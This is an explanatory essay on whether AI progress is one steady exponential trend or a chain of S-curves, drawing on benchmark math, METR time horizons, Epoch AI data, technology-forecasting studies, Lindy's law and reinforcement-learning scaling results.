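# Whether AI progress is one growth trend or a chain of S-curves, and what starts each new one

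## Growth curves and how AI progress is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) has grown quickly by nearly every measure researchers track. Developers train models with more computation each year, and the models take in longer texts and larger images and complete harder tasks. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, long stretches of these trends look like straight lines.

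Those lines have two common readings. One treats them as a single steady trend, which forecasters may extend until something stops it. The other treats them as a chain of S-curves, in which some method or wave of investment sets off fast growth, the growth levels off at a ceiling, and another curve has to take over. Both readings can fit every year so far and still give different forecasts for the next five, because a chain continues only if somebody starts the next curve. The open questions are whether AI progress is one trend or a chain and, if it is a chain, what determines the start rate, meaning the number of new S-curves that begin per year.

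### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor every year. If it starts at x₀ and the yearly factor is g, its value after t years is

x(t) = x₀ · g^t

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log x(t) = log x₀ + t · log g

This is the equation of a straight line in t with slope log g. A logarithmic chart plots log x on its vertical axis, so growth by a constant yearly factor appears as a straight line, and a change in that factor appears as a bend. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the growth rate since 2020 of the computation behind leading language models in three equivalent forms: 5 times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year.

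The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic curve:

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling and r sets the steepness. The date t₀ is the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling and growth begins to slow. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than the 1 beside it, so the formula is approximately K · e^(r(t − t₀)), which is ordinary exponential growth. The S-curve falls below this exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. For example, it is 2% below the exponential when it has reached 2% of its ceiling, and 50% below at the inflection point.

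In a made-up example, exponential growth and an S-curve differ little in the early years. Both quantities below start at about 1 and double yearly at first, but the S-curve has a ceiling of 1,024 and an inflection point in year 10.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve | S-curve's growth over the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00× |
| 2 | 4 | 3.98 | 1.99× |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 1.97× |
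| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 1.89× |
| 8 | 256 | 205 | 1.67× |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 1.33× |
| 12 | 4,096 | 819 | 1.11× |
| 14 | 16,384 | 964 | 1.03× |

Up to year 4, no realistic measurement of AI could tell the columns apart. Estimating the ceiling is even harder. An S-curve that began the same way but had twice the ceiling would be at 62.1 in year 6 instead of 60.2. That 3% difference is far smaller than the noise in most AI data.

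METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, faces this problem with its own measurements of AI ability over time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not fit a logistic curve because it has seen no slowing, and because small differences in data from only the left side of the curve can produce very different ceilings. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust a fitted ceiling, but it is not evidence that no ceiling exists. The forum post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* illustrates this with four types of curve that fit METR's data equally well but diverge when extended into the future.

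The inflection point is also easy to miss on a logarithmic chart, because the S-curve bends from the start. Its slope at any moment is proportional to 1 − x/K, so the bend is imperceptible at first. By the inflection point, the slope has fallen to half its starting value.

### What people mean by "flattening"

Disputes about whether AI progress is slowing often mix up claims that need different evidence. The strongest claim is that the measured quantity itself flattens, meaning that it approaches a ceiling and the factor by which it grows each year approaches 1. A test score that rises only from 97% to 98% is flat in this sense, and changing the chart's axis doesn't alter that.

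A weaker claim is that growth continues but the growth factor falls. For example, Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity added each quarter by new AI chip sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A factor of 2.5 a year still means a sixfold rise in two years and nearly a hundredfold rise in five, though someone who saw the line bend on a logarithmic chart might well call it a plateau. A growth phase is a stretch of years with a roughly constant yearly factor, and a trend break is a date at which the factor changes or the series jumps. A drop in the factor could be a break between two steady phases or the early bend of an S-curve, and only later data can show which.

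One component can also flatten while the total keeps growing. The computing power buyers get from chips equals their spending times the performance they get per dollar. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar barely moved from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But new capacity was already growing about sixfold in 2023, so nearly all of that growth must have come from spending.

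The chain-of-S-curves view depends on the possibility that curves which each flatten can add up to sustained growth. Suppose that each new curve raises the ceiling tenfold and that a new one starts every two years. Although each curve flattens, the total grows by a factor of about 3.2 a year on average (the square root of ten). If a new curve starts only every four years, the average falls to about 1.8. The average growth rate therefore depends on both how often new curves start and how much each one raises the ceiling. If new curves started less often, an observer would see only a lower growth factor.

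### Inputs and results

Some data series measure what developers put into a model, and others measure what the model can do. The simplest input measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations, in FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. It grows when developers run more chips in parallel, run them for longer, or buy better ones. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Researchers mostly track training compute and parameter count for frontier models, those among the largest or most capable at their release.

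Context length is the number of tokens (word pieces) that a language model can take in at once. Image resolution is the number of pixels in the images that a model accepts or produces. Both fit better with the inputs, though neither fits the division perfectly, because they are limits that a developer designs into a model and uses computation to support. A model that accepts a million tokens may still use them poorly. People quote resolution sometimes as the length of a side and sometimes as a pixel count. An image twice as wide and twice as high has four times the pixels, so a series in pixels rises twice as steeply on a logarithmic chart as the same series in side lengths.

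The two main measures of results are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both exist because test scores, the obvious way to measure ability, have a defect.

### Why a test score has to bend

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored from 0 to 100%. Scores stay flat while every question is too hard for models, climb during the years when models can answer some questions but not others, and level off once every question is easy. Steady improvement in models across that range therefore produces an S-shaped curve of scores.

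Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put this into a formula:

score = σ(α · (C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the score is 50%. The slope α depends on how widely the questions differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models quickly go from failing most of them to passing most of them. If capability rises by the same amount every year, the score follows a logistic curve over time, with its inflection point at the date when C reaches D.

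The speed of that rise depends on the benchmark as much as on how fast AI improves. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). Going from an expected score of 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. At the recent pace Epoch estimates, 14 points a year, models would cover that range in two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI. Somebody who saw only the ARC-AGI scores could easily mistake this steady progress for a sudden breakthrough followed by a plateau.

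The exact logistic shape is chosen for convenience, and when Ho and colleagues replaced it with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, the fit was about as good. The limits can also differ from 0 and 100%, since random guessing earns 25% on four-option questions and mistakes in the answer key can hold the best possible score below 100%. Scores have to flatten as they approach their upper limit, so a saturated benchmark is very weak evidence that AI progress itself follows an S-curve.

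### How ECI and the time horizon avoid the ceiling

ECI estimates capability from scores on many benchmarks at once. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because it can't separate models that all score near zero or near full marks. The first GPT models would all score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while OpenAI's later o1 and o3 would both score close to full marks on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to put those benchmarks on one scale. Suppose one model scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 10% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. By the formula, this model is 22 points above the easy benchmark and 22 below the hard one, so the benchmarks are 44 points apart. A model that scores 50% on the easy benchmark and another that scores 50% on the hard one must then also be 44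 points apart, even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

The real calculation estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together. Ho and colleagues used least squares on 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and uses a Bayesian fit that also gives each model a range of uncertainty. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would stretching the scale and adjusting the slopes to match, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

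The resulting scale has no maximum. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't force capability to follow a line or an S-curve over time. In practice, though, the supply of hard tests limits the index. Scores near 0 or 100% barely separate one model from another, and Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. If models saturated all the benchmarks at once, the index would have very little data for comparing them.

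METR's time horizon takes its units from human work instead. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled professionals on most of them, for a total of 2,529 hours. The tasks run from about a second to 30 hours. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds; speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, by writing custom code for graphics chips, takes eight hours. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted its successes and failures to

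p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task. When t equals h the predicted chance is one half, so h is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. The number β determines how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. Asking for 80% success instead gives horizons four to six times shorter, with almost the same growth over time.

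A logistic curve also appears here, but it runs across task lengths for one model on one date and has no bearing on the shape of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that the fit does not use release dates, and that the exponential growth of the horizon is a finding from the data. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system can work on its own. AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

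Hours have no upper bound, so the horizon has no built-in ceiling. Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues, so any single horizon is a doubtful measure of "human time". But if every time in the suite were too long by the same factor, all the points on a logarithmic chart would shift by the same distance and the slope would not change. The slope also held up fairly well when the tasks changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that after the move to a larger suite, the new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the old margins of error.

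To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes, and its suite has run short of tasks that the strongest models fail. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, its horizon was estimated at 12 hours, with a margin from 5 to 66 hours. METR later marked all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

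A deeper problem with both measures is that "steady" depends on the scale. Steady progress is a straight line when ECI is plotted on a linear scale and the time horizon on a logarithmic one. When ECI began, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the horizon. But equal multiples of the horizon are not always equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

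## The view that AI grows along one steady trend

Joel Becker of METR writes in *Straight lines on graphs* that argument rarely converts anyone to this view. People tend to adopt it after noticing that extending the line would have been more accurate than their own guesses about how AI would develop. He starts from the assumption that AI's abilities differ widely between fields but improve at a similar pace, doubling every 3 to 7 months. He says that he doesn't believe this literally, and that his post illustrates the intuition more than it supports it. Old forecasts whose dates have passed provide better support.

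### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-3, then the largest model, in late May 2020. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, 2.8 years later. If training compute grows by a factor g each year, the largest model at that date should have used

3 × 10²³ × g^2.8

Epoch AI summarizes the trend as growth in training compute of 4 to 5 times a year. At those rates, GPT-4 would have used roughly 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch estimates that it used 2 × 10²⁵, which is equivalent to growth of 4.5 times a year. Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, would have used 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ at the same rates, and its estimated total is 5 × 10²⁵.

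| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Growth over 2.8 years | Forecast for March 2023 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | Moore's law: transistors on a chip double every two years | 2.6× | 8 × 10²³ |
| 3.2× | Notable AI models, 2010 to June 2020 | 26× | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| 4× | Epoch AI's lower figure, data to May 2024 | 49× | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 5× | Epoch AI's upper figure, data to May 2024 | 91× | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
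| 6.9× | Frontier models, 2010 to June 2020 | 223× | 6.7 × 10²⁵ |

The match is less impressive than it looks, because Epoch AI calculated the rate of 4 to 5 from data that already included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A forecaster in June 2020 would have had the rates of 3.2 and 6.9 instead. GPT-4 falls between the two resulting forecasts, but they differ by more than a factor of eight. The frontier rate of 6.9, the natural choice for predicting the next record model, gives a forecast more than three times too high, because frontier growth had already slowed around 2018. Still, both forecasts are much closer than one that assumes training compute would grow only as fast as Moore's law, which is 25 times too low.

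The trend has also been tested once against data that came after it was published. In 2022 Epoch AI reported that the compute used to train notable models had grown by a factor of about 4 a year since 2010. From then until May 2024 it grew by a factor of 4.4 a year. The earlier trend continued, although with only two years of data, the 90% interval for the new rate runs from 1.5 to 11.8.

### Forecasts that growth is about to stop

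In his May 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that all exponential growth ends, but objects that people who predict when it will end tend to say "now". In countries with falling birth rates, the United Nations has repeatedly forecast that the fall would slow, but it has continued at the same rate. The International Energy Agency's yearly World Energy Outlook kept predicting that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. His leading example is an S-curve that a Wharton team fitted to METR's time horizons shortly before a new model overshot it.

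Such errors plausibly arise because a forecaster can list what is driving growth today and see how each driver will run out, but can't list substitutes that nobody has invented. The visible drivers may also depend on something more durable, such as the profit to be made from the next improvement, which leads people to look for a new driver when an old one fails. A forecast based only on the known drivers will then be too low.

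But Alexander chose his cases because the forecasts were badly wrong, so we can't tell from them how often forecasters predict the end of a trend too early. His essay also includes a trend that did stop, the airspeed record, which has stood at about 3,500 km/h since engineers reached the limits of the last type of engine. And a forecaster who in 2009 extended Spain's earlier economic growth through the following decade would have been far off.

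Expert forecasts can also overestimate progress. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, cite forecasts that underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by about a factor of three for several decades. Their paper also contains a solar forecast that complicates Alexander's. They calculated that if past growth simply continued, solar would reach 20% of energy consumption by 2027, while an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency had solar panels supplying 16% of electricity in 2050. The agency may well have been too cautious, but the extrapolation was much too high, since solar power in 2026 is still far short of a fifth of the world's energy.

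### Tests on many technologies at once

Anecdotes can support either view, so the better evidence comes from researchers who tested one forecasting rule on every technology they could find data for. They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available at some past date, then comparing it with what happened.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested rules for forecasting the unit costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. A general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, forecast nearly as well as the best rule. It worked for chemicals and energy as well as computers, though their costs fell more slowly. Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. For electricity from home solar panels, the method gave 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with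 an expected range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range is four times the bottom in 2020 and more than 25 times the bottom in 2030.

Farmer and Lafond looked more closely at how the errors grow. In their model the logarithm of cost, y, moves each year by an average amount μ plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The shocks don't cancel out. A bad year shifts the whole later path, and the line continues from the new level. With a slope estimated from m yearly changes, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is proportional to

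τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from shocks that add up after the forecast, and the second from error in the estimated slope. With m = 5, the value they used for most of their tests, the typical error at ten years is five times the error at one year. In the real data, good years also tended to follow good years and bad years bad ones, which made the errors larger still. But across more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years, the errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

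This is the strongest evidence that technological trends tend to persist, but it has limits. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that were clearly improving, dropping nuclear power among others. That is reasonable for studying improvement, but it removes some of the trends that failed. Even for the technologies they kept, forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic, whereas the typical mistake in Alexander's examples is underestimating progress.

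AI training compute has also grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, faster than any technology in this sample improved. The fastest was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Farmer and Lafond found that the faster a technology improved, the larger its random shocks. They also tested costs, while training compute is a quantity that developers choose and pay for. Their results make it reasonable to expect the price of computation to keep falling, but give much less reason to expect companies to keep buying several times as much of it each year.

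### Why a total can be steadier than its parts

Costs fall surprisingly evenly, given that inventions arrive irregularly. One explanation is that many small advances average out. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the computing needs of genetics, describes the long exponential trends of the computer industry as many S-curves added together, each from a separate innovation. On this account, progress can be both a steady trend and a series of S-curves, depending on the scale at which it is measured.

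Suppose that 25 advances contribute to a year's progress, and that each one's contribution typically varies by 50% around its average. If they vary independently, the total typically varies by only 50%/√25 = 10%, because the percentage variation shrinks with the square root of the number of advances. With 100 advances, it would be 5%. Progress would look like a nearly straight line even though nobody could have predicted any single advance.

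Independence is the weak point. If each pair of contributions has a correlation ρ, the variation in a total of n advances is

50% × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With a correlation of only 0.25, the 25 advances together vary by 26% instead of 10%, and adding more advances can't bring that below 25%. Advances in AI are clearly correlated, because most of them need chips and the same few companies pay for most of the chips, so a fall in investment would hit them all together. Averaging therefore does little to protect the trend against a shortage of money, though it does protect it against the failure of any one idea.

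Research on costs can't say how much such a shortage would matter. The rule that did slightly better than Moore's law in the test by Nagy and colleagues was Wright's law, in which cost depends on experience, measured as the total number of units ever produced. The two laws have very different implications. Under Moore's law cost falls with the calendar, and under Wright's law it stops falling when production stops. Yet if cumulative production grows exponentially, the two make identical forecasts:

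cost = B · e^(−mt) and production = A · e^(gt) together give cost ∝ production^(−m/g)

In nearly all the 62 cases, production grew roughly exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later confirmed that Wright's law is only slightly more accurate and that the two laws usually miss in the same direction. So these technologies improved steadily during decades when people kept making more of them. The data provide little evidence about whether they would have improved as steadily without that growth, which is the question that matters most for AI if spending slows.

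### Lindy's law as a default

Alexander prefers to forecast from an understanding of what drives a trend. Forecasters only partly understand what drives AI progress. They know roughly what data centres cost, but not why adding computation keeps working or how long researchers will keep finding new methods. When nobody understands a trend, he proposes using Lindy's law, under which a process should continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

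Suppose a trend is T years old, and that the present is a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life already over is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next t years if that fraction is greater than T/(T + t), so

P(end within t years) = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

This is a Pareto distribution with exponent 1. Alexander dates the "scaling era" from 2019, which made it 7 years old when he wrote. The chance that it ends within 2 years is 2/(7 + 2) = 2/9, or 22%. The chance that it ends within 7 years is one half, so another seven years is the median forecast. (The average is infinite, because the formula leaves some chance of enormously long lives.)

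The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott offered this formula as a way to predict how long almost anything will last, including the Berlin Wall and the human species. The physicist Carlton Caves criticized it long before anyone applied it to AI. His paper *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) applies the formula to a woman on her 50th birthday and gets a one-in-three chance that she will live past 150. That is absurd because we know roughly how long people live. Learning something's age only rules out shorter lifespans, and the rest of the forecast has to come from prior beliefs about how long such things last.

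Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives the law a better footing. A trend doesn't have to become sturdier with age. Its yearly risk of ending can be constant, provided that the observer doesn't know how large the risk is, because each year of survival is evidence that it is small. Alexander's formula follows from one simple version of this. If the risk is λ, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−λT). If all values of λ seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that a trend of age T survives another t years is

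∫ e^(−λ(T + t)) dλ / ∫ e^(−λT) dλ = T/(T + t)

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. In this version, though, the past is informative only while λ stays the same. If growth now has a different source from the growth of 2019, the years before the change say little about how long the new source will last.

The forecast therefore depends on when the present trend began, and there are many possible dates. Alexander's follow-up essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design behind current language models) in 2017, chatbots in 2022, and the methods behind reasoning models in 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI released the first one in September 2024.

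| Start of the present trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| Alexander's "scaling era", 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Chatbots, 2022 | 4 years | 33% |
| Reasoning models, September 2024 | 1 year 8 months | 54% |

An "end" here means any change in the trend's shape, so the 54% includes the chance that progress speeds up. Even so, the same rule applied on the same day gives probabilities from 11% to 54%.

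Someone who sees AI as one trend will answer that nothing new began in 2024. Becker is sceptical that reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models, explains the apparent speed-up in METR's time horizons around then. He suspects that the tasks METR measures have come to resemble the tasks that companies train on, and points out that about 20 effective data points are too few to reliably distinguish a break in the trend from noise. He may be right, but he is judging whether AI progress is one trend or several, and Lindy's law was supposed to provide a default for people who couldn't judge that.

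### Whether a forecast needs an end

A more modest defence of the straight line is that it is only a local approximation. Physicists treat a spring's force as proportional to its stretch, though they know this fails if the spring is stretched far enough. Similarly, a forecaster can extend an exponential for a year or two without any opinion on where it stops. Adding a bend would help only if the forecaster could date it, which is hard with noisy early data, as *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* explains. People who draw the bend anyway tend to put the present near the middle of the curve, which can be a worse mistake than leaving the bend out.

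Critics reply that the omission misleads readers, who see a line that rises forever and make decisions about money and careers as if it will. A model that always predicts a person will be alive tomorrow, because they have been alive every day so far, is wrong only once, but it fails to predict their death. The critics want forecasters to name the resource that will run out and give a range of dates, however wide.

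How much an S-curve forecast differs from an exponential one depends on how many doubling times the forecast covers. For a quantity now at 1% of its ceiling, the S-curve forecast is only 3% lower after two doubling times, but more than half lower after seven. The computation behind leading language models doubles every 5.2 months, so two doubling times take ten months and seven take three years. A plain exponential therefore works well for forecasting next year's models but poorly for a five-year forecast, unless the forecaster has reason to think the ceiling is thousands of times higher than the present level.

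Fast growth also makes the critics' demand easier to meet. When growth is fivefold a year, a ceiling ten times higher delays the bend by only 17 months. Someone who could estimate the ceiling to within a factor of ten, for example from how much money or electricity developers can get, could date the bend to within about a year and a half.

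## The view that AI growth is a chain of S-curves

A forecaster who knows a curve's ceiling can work out when that curve will bend. But total growth will slow then only if no new curve has started to rise by then. On the chain view, AI has kept growing because developers found new things to scale up before the old ones ran out.

### How a chain produces a straight line

Suppose that each new technique multiplies some quantity by M over its whole life, and that a new technique starts every T years. In t years, t/T techniques start, and together they multiply the quantity by M^(t/T). The average growth factor per year is therefore

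g = M^(1/T)

The start rate, 1/T, sits in the exponent, so doubling it squares the yearly growth factor. With M = 10, as in the earlier example, the formula gives:

| Gap between starts (T) | Starts per year | Average yearly growth | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.25 | 1.8× | 316× |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 3.2× | 100,000× |
| 1 year | 1 | 10× | 10 billion× |

Weaker techniques can produce the same growth if they arrive more often. To average growth of 3.2 times a year with techniques that each only double the quantity, developers need a new one about every seven months. Someone who sees only the total can measure g, but can't tell whether it comes from a few large gains or many small ones.

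The chain looks like a straight line on a logarithmic chart if its curves overlap enough. Suppose M = 10 and T = 2, and each technique's contribution follows a logistic curve on that chart. If a technique takes two years to go from 10% to 90% of its rise, the next one reaches 10% as the current one reaches 90%. Growth at any moment then stays between 2.5 and 4.0 times a year, and the total is never more than 8% away from an exponential. Few AI data series are precise enough to show a ripple of that size. If each rise takes only one year, growth varies between 1.3 and 12.6 times a year, and the chart shows an obvious staircase.

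All this assumes that each technique multiplies the total. If each instead adds a fixed amount, the total grows linearly, and its curve flattens on a logarithmic chart. For example, if the total starts at 10 and each technique adds 10, the first technique doubles it, but the tenth raises it only 10%, from 100 to 110. Additive techniques can sustain exponential growth only if their gains keep growing. To go from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000, they must add 9, then 90, then 900.

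Some techniques clearly multiply the effect of a developer's computation, as when a training method halves the computation needed for a given result. Whether gains in measured ability add or multiply depends on the scale. ECI stays on its straight line if each gain adds the same number of points, while the time horizon must grow by the same factor each time to stay on its trend.

### Steps and waits in older technologies

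Moore's law is the usual precedent. Computer builders went from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors, and chipmakers then replaced one manufacturing method after another while transistor counts kept doubling. Smooth growth in transistor counts fits both a chain of S-curves and a single trend, so records of individual technologies are more informative for deciding between the two views.

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, recorded the best performance of any product on sale each year for 25 technologies in lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transmission and car batteries. The measures included the screen resolution of monitors and the energy density of batteries. They then withheld the last five years of data and used several models to forecast them. One model was an exponential, three were single S-curves, and one, called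 Step And Wait, assumed that performance stays flat for a random time and then jumps by a random amount.

Step And Wait did best. When the models could also use information such as the number of competing technologies, its median error was 0.13 on a logarithmic scale, against 0.30 for the exponential and 0.31 for the logistic curve. It had the lowest error, or shared it, on 10 of the 25 technologies. In percentage terms, though, all three had a median error of 7%. Many technologies changed little over five years, and when the models had only the performance records, a forecast of no change (0.24) beat the exponential (0.45) and the logistic curve (0.27).

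Sood and colleagues estimated long-run growth by dividing the average step, measured in logarithms, by the average wait. This is equivalent to the start-rate formula, since log g = (log M)/T. It also works for irregular steps if M and T are averages.

| Technology | Typical step | Typical wait | Yearly growth from step and wait | Yearly growth from an exponential fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent bulbs | 1.1× | 19.7 years | 1.01× | 1.02× |
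| LCD monitors | 1.6× | 3.3 years | 1.16× | 1.23× |
| Magnetic memory | 1.4× | 1.25 years | 1.32× | 1.36× |
| Wireless data transfer | 6.2× | 2.7 years | 1.97× | 1.82× |
| Fibre optics | 8.9× | 1.9 years | 3.2× | 1.55× |

Magnetic memory improved in smaller steps than LCD monitors, but it improved faster overall because its steps came more than twice as often. The two ways of estimating growth mostly agree, but they differ by a factor of two for fibre optics, so estimates based on the average step size and the average wait between steps can be quite wrong for a single technology.

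An older technology could also retake the lead after a newer one passed it. LCD monitors overtook cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, but the tubes regained the lead for a few years before LCDs passed them for good in 2001. The old curve was therefore not finished when the new one first overtook it.

These results seem to conflict with the hindcasts on costs, where assuming a constant yearly percentage change worked well. A plausible explanation is that the cost of a transistor averages many improvements by many firms. The best LCD monitor on sale depends on far fewer improvements, so individual steps remain visible in its record.

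The way Sood and colleagues recorded performance also makes steps more likely to appear in their data. A technology might improve in the laboratory for three years and then show up as a single jump when a product went on sale. AI data have the same problem because developers release frontier models months apart, so measured performance would rise in steps even if the underlying research advanced smoothly.

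### Growth modes in economic history

The economist Robin Hanson applied a similar idea to all of human history in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He fitted growth models to 54 estimates of world economic output going back to 2 million BC. His preferred model has three growth modes, with output doubling every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in farming, and every 6.3 years in industry. Its average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best single accelerating curve, which also reached infinite output in 2004.

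Hanson's modes are not S-curves. Each one is an exponential that keeps going, and a new mode takes over because it grows faster:

total = x₀ · 2^(t/D₁) + y₀ · 2^(t/D₂), with D₂ much shorter than D₁

Hanson's preferred version replaces the plain sum with a formula that allows transitions to be sharper or more gradual. A new mode makes the whole economy grow much faster, whereas a new S-curve in a steady chain only keeps growth at its old rate. If AI progress followed Hanson's pattern, its chart would show straight segments, each steeper than the last.

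In his account, S-curves occur within each mode. Many processes grow faster than the economy around them, and almost all of them slow down once the size of the economy limits them. Very rarely, one changes the economy so deeply that total growth speeds up to match it. On this view, most new AI techniques would be ordinary S-curves, and one that permanently raised the growth rate would be a rare exception.

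History gives little help in predicting when the next growth mode will start. In the December 2000 version of his paper, Hanson reports that each mode multiplied world output by a roughly stable factor of a few hundred. How long the modes lasted varied far more. Hunting lasted about 2 million years before farming overtook it, and farming lasted about 7,000. Hanson therefore extrapolated from how much output grew in each mode rather than from its duration. If industry had lasted for as much growth as hunting or farming, a new mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996, with output doubling every week or two. No such mode began. Two earlier transitions are too few to show how much growth in a mode can vary.

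Even the existence of separate modes is disputed. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes the same history as continuous acceleration, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. By its account, each time the economy doubles, the amount it adds per year is multiplied by about 2.8 to 3.4, compared with exactly 2 under exponential growth. Estimates of ancient output are so rough that the dispute may remain unresolved for a long time.

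### A measured ceiling in reinforcement learning

AI researchers can experiment on one component while holding the others fixed. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) did this for reinforcement learning in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip). In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Every 100 training steps, they had the model answer 1,000 problems it had not trained on, 16 times each, and recorded the share of correct answers.

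They fitted that share, R, to the computation C spent on reinforcement learning:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start. A is the ceiling, the score that the model would approach with unlimited computation. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B sets the steepness of the curve. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much computation, which is 81 times for B = 1 and 9 times for B = 2. Two of the methods they compared, with B = 2.01 and B = 1.77, needed about 9 and 12 times as much computation for the same stretch.

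The formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of computation, so how many years the curve lasts depends on how quickly developers increase their computing budgets. Khatri and colleagues note that computation for reinforcement learning rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3. At that pace, a curve with B = 2 could go through most of its rise in a single model generation, and developers would then need the next curve.

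The ceiling depended on the training recipe. Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeated runs of one recipe gave ceilings within 0.015 of their average, so a rise of 0.09 is too large to be chance. Letting the model write answers of up to 32,000 tokens during training, instead of 14,000, also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress, as did using larger batches of problems. Because of the slower start, a developer who compared recipes after short runs would have rejected both of these changes.

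Other choices, such as how to average the training signal across answers, mostly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. This lets us define "a new S-curve" fairly exactly, as one with a higher ceiling, A. Raising B or lowering C_mid brings forward gains that were already possible, so once the old curve has flattened, only a higher A can keep progress going.

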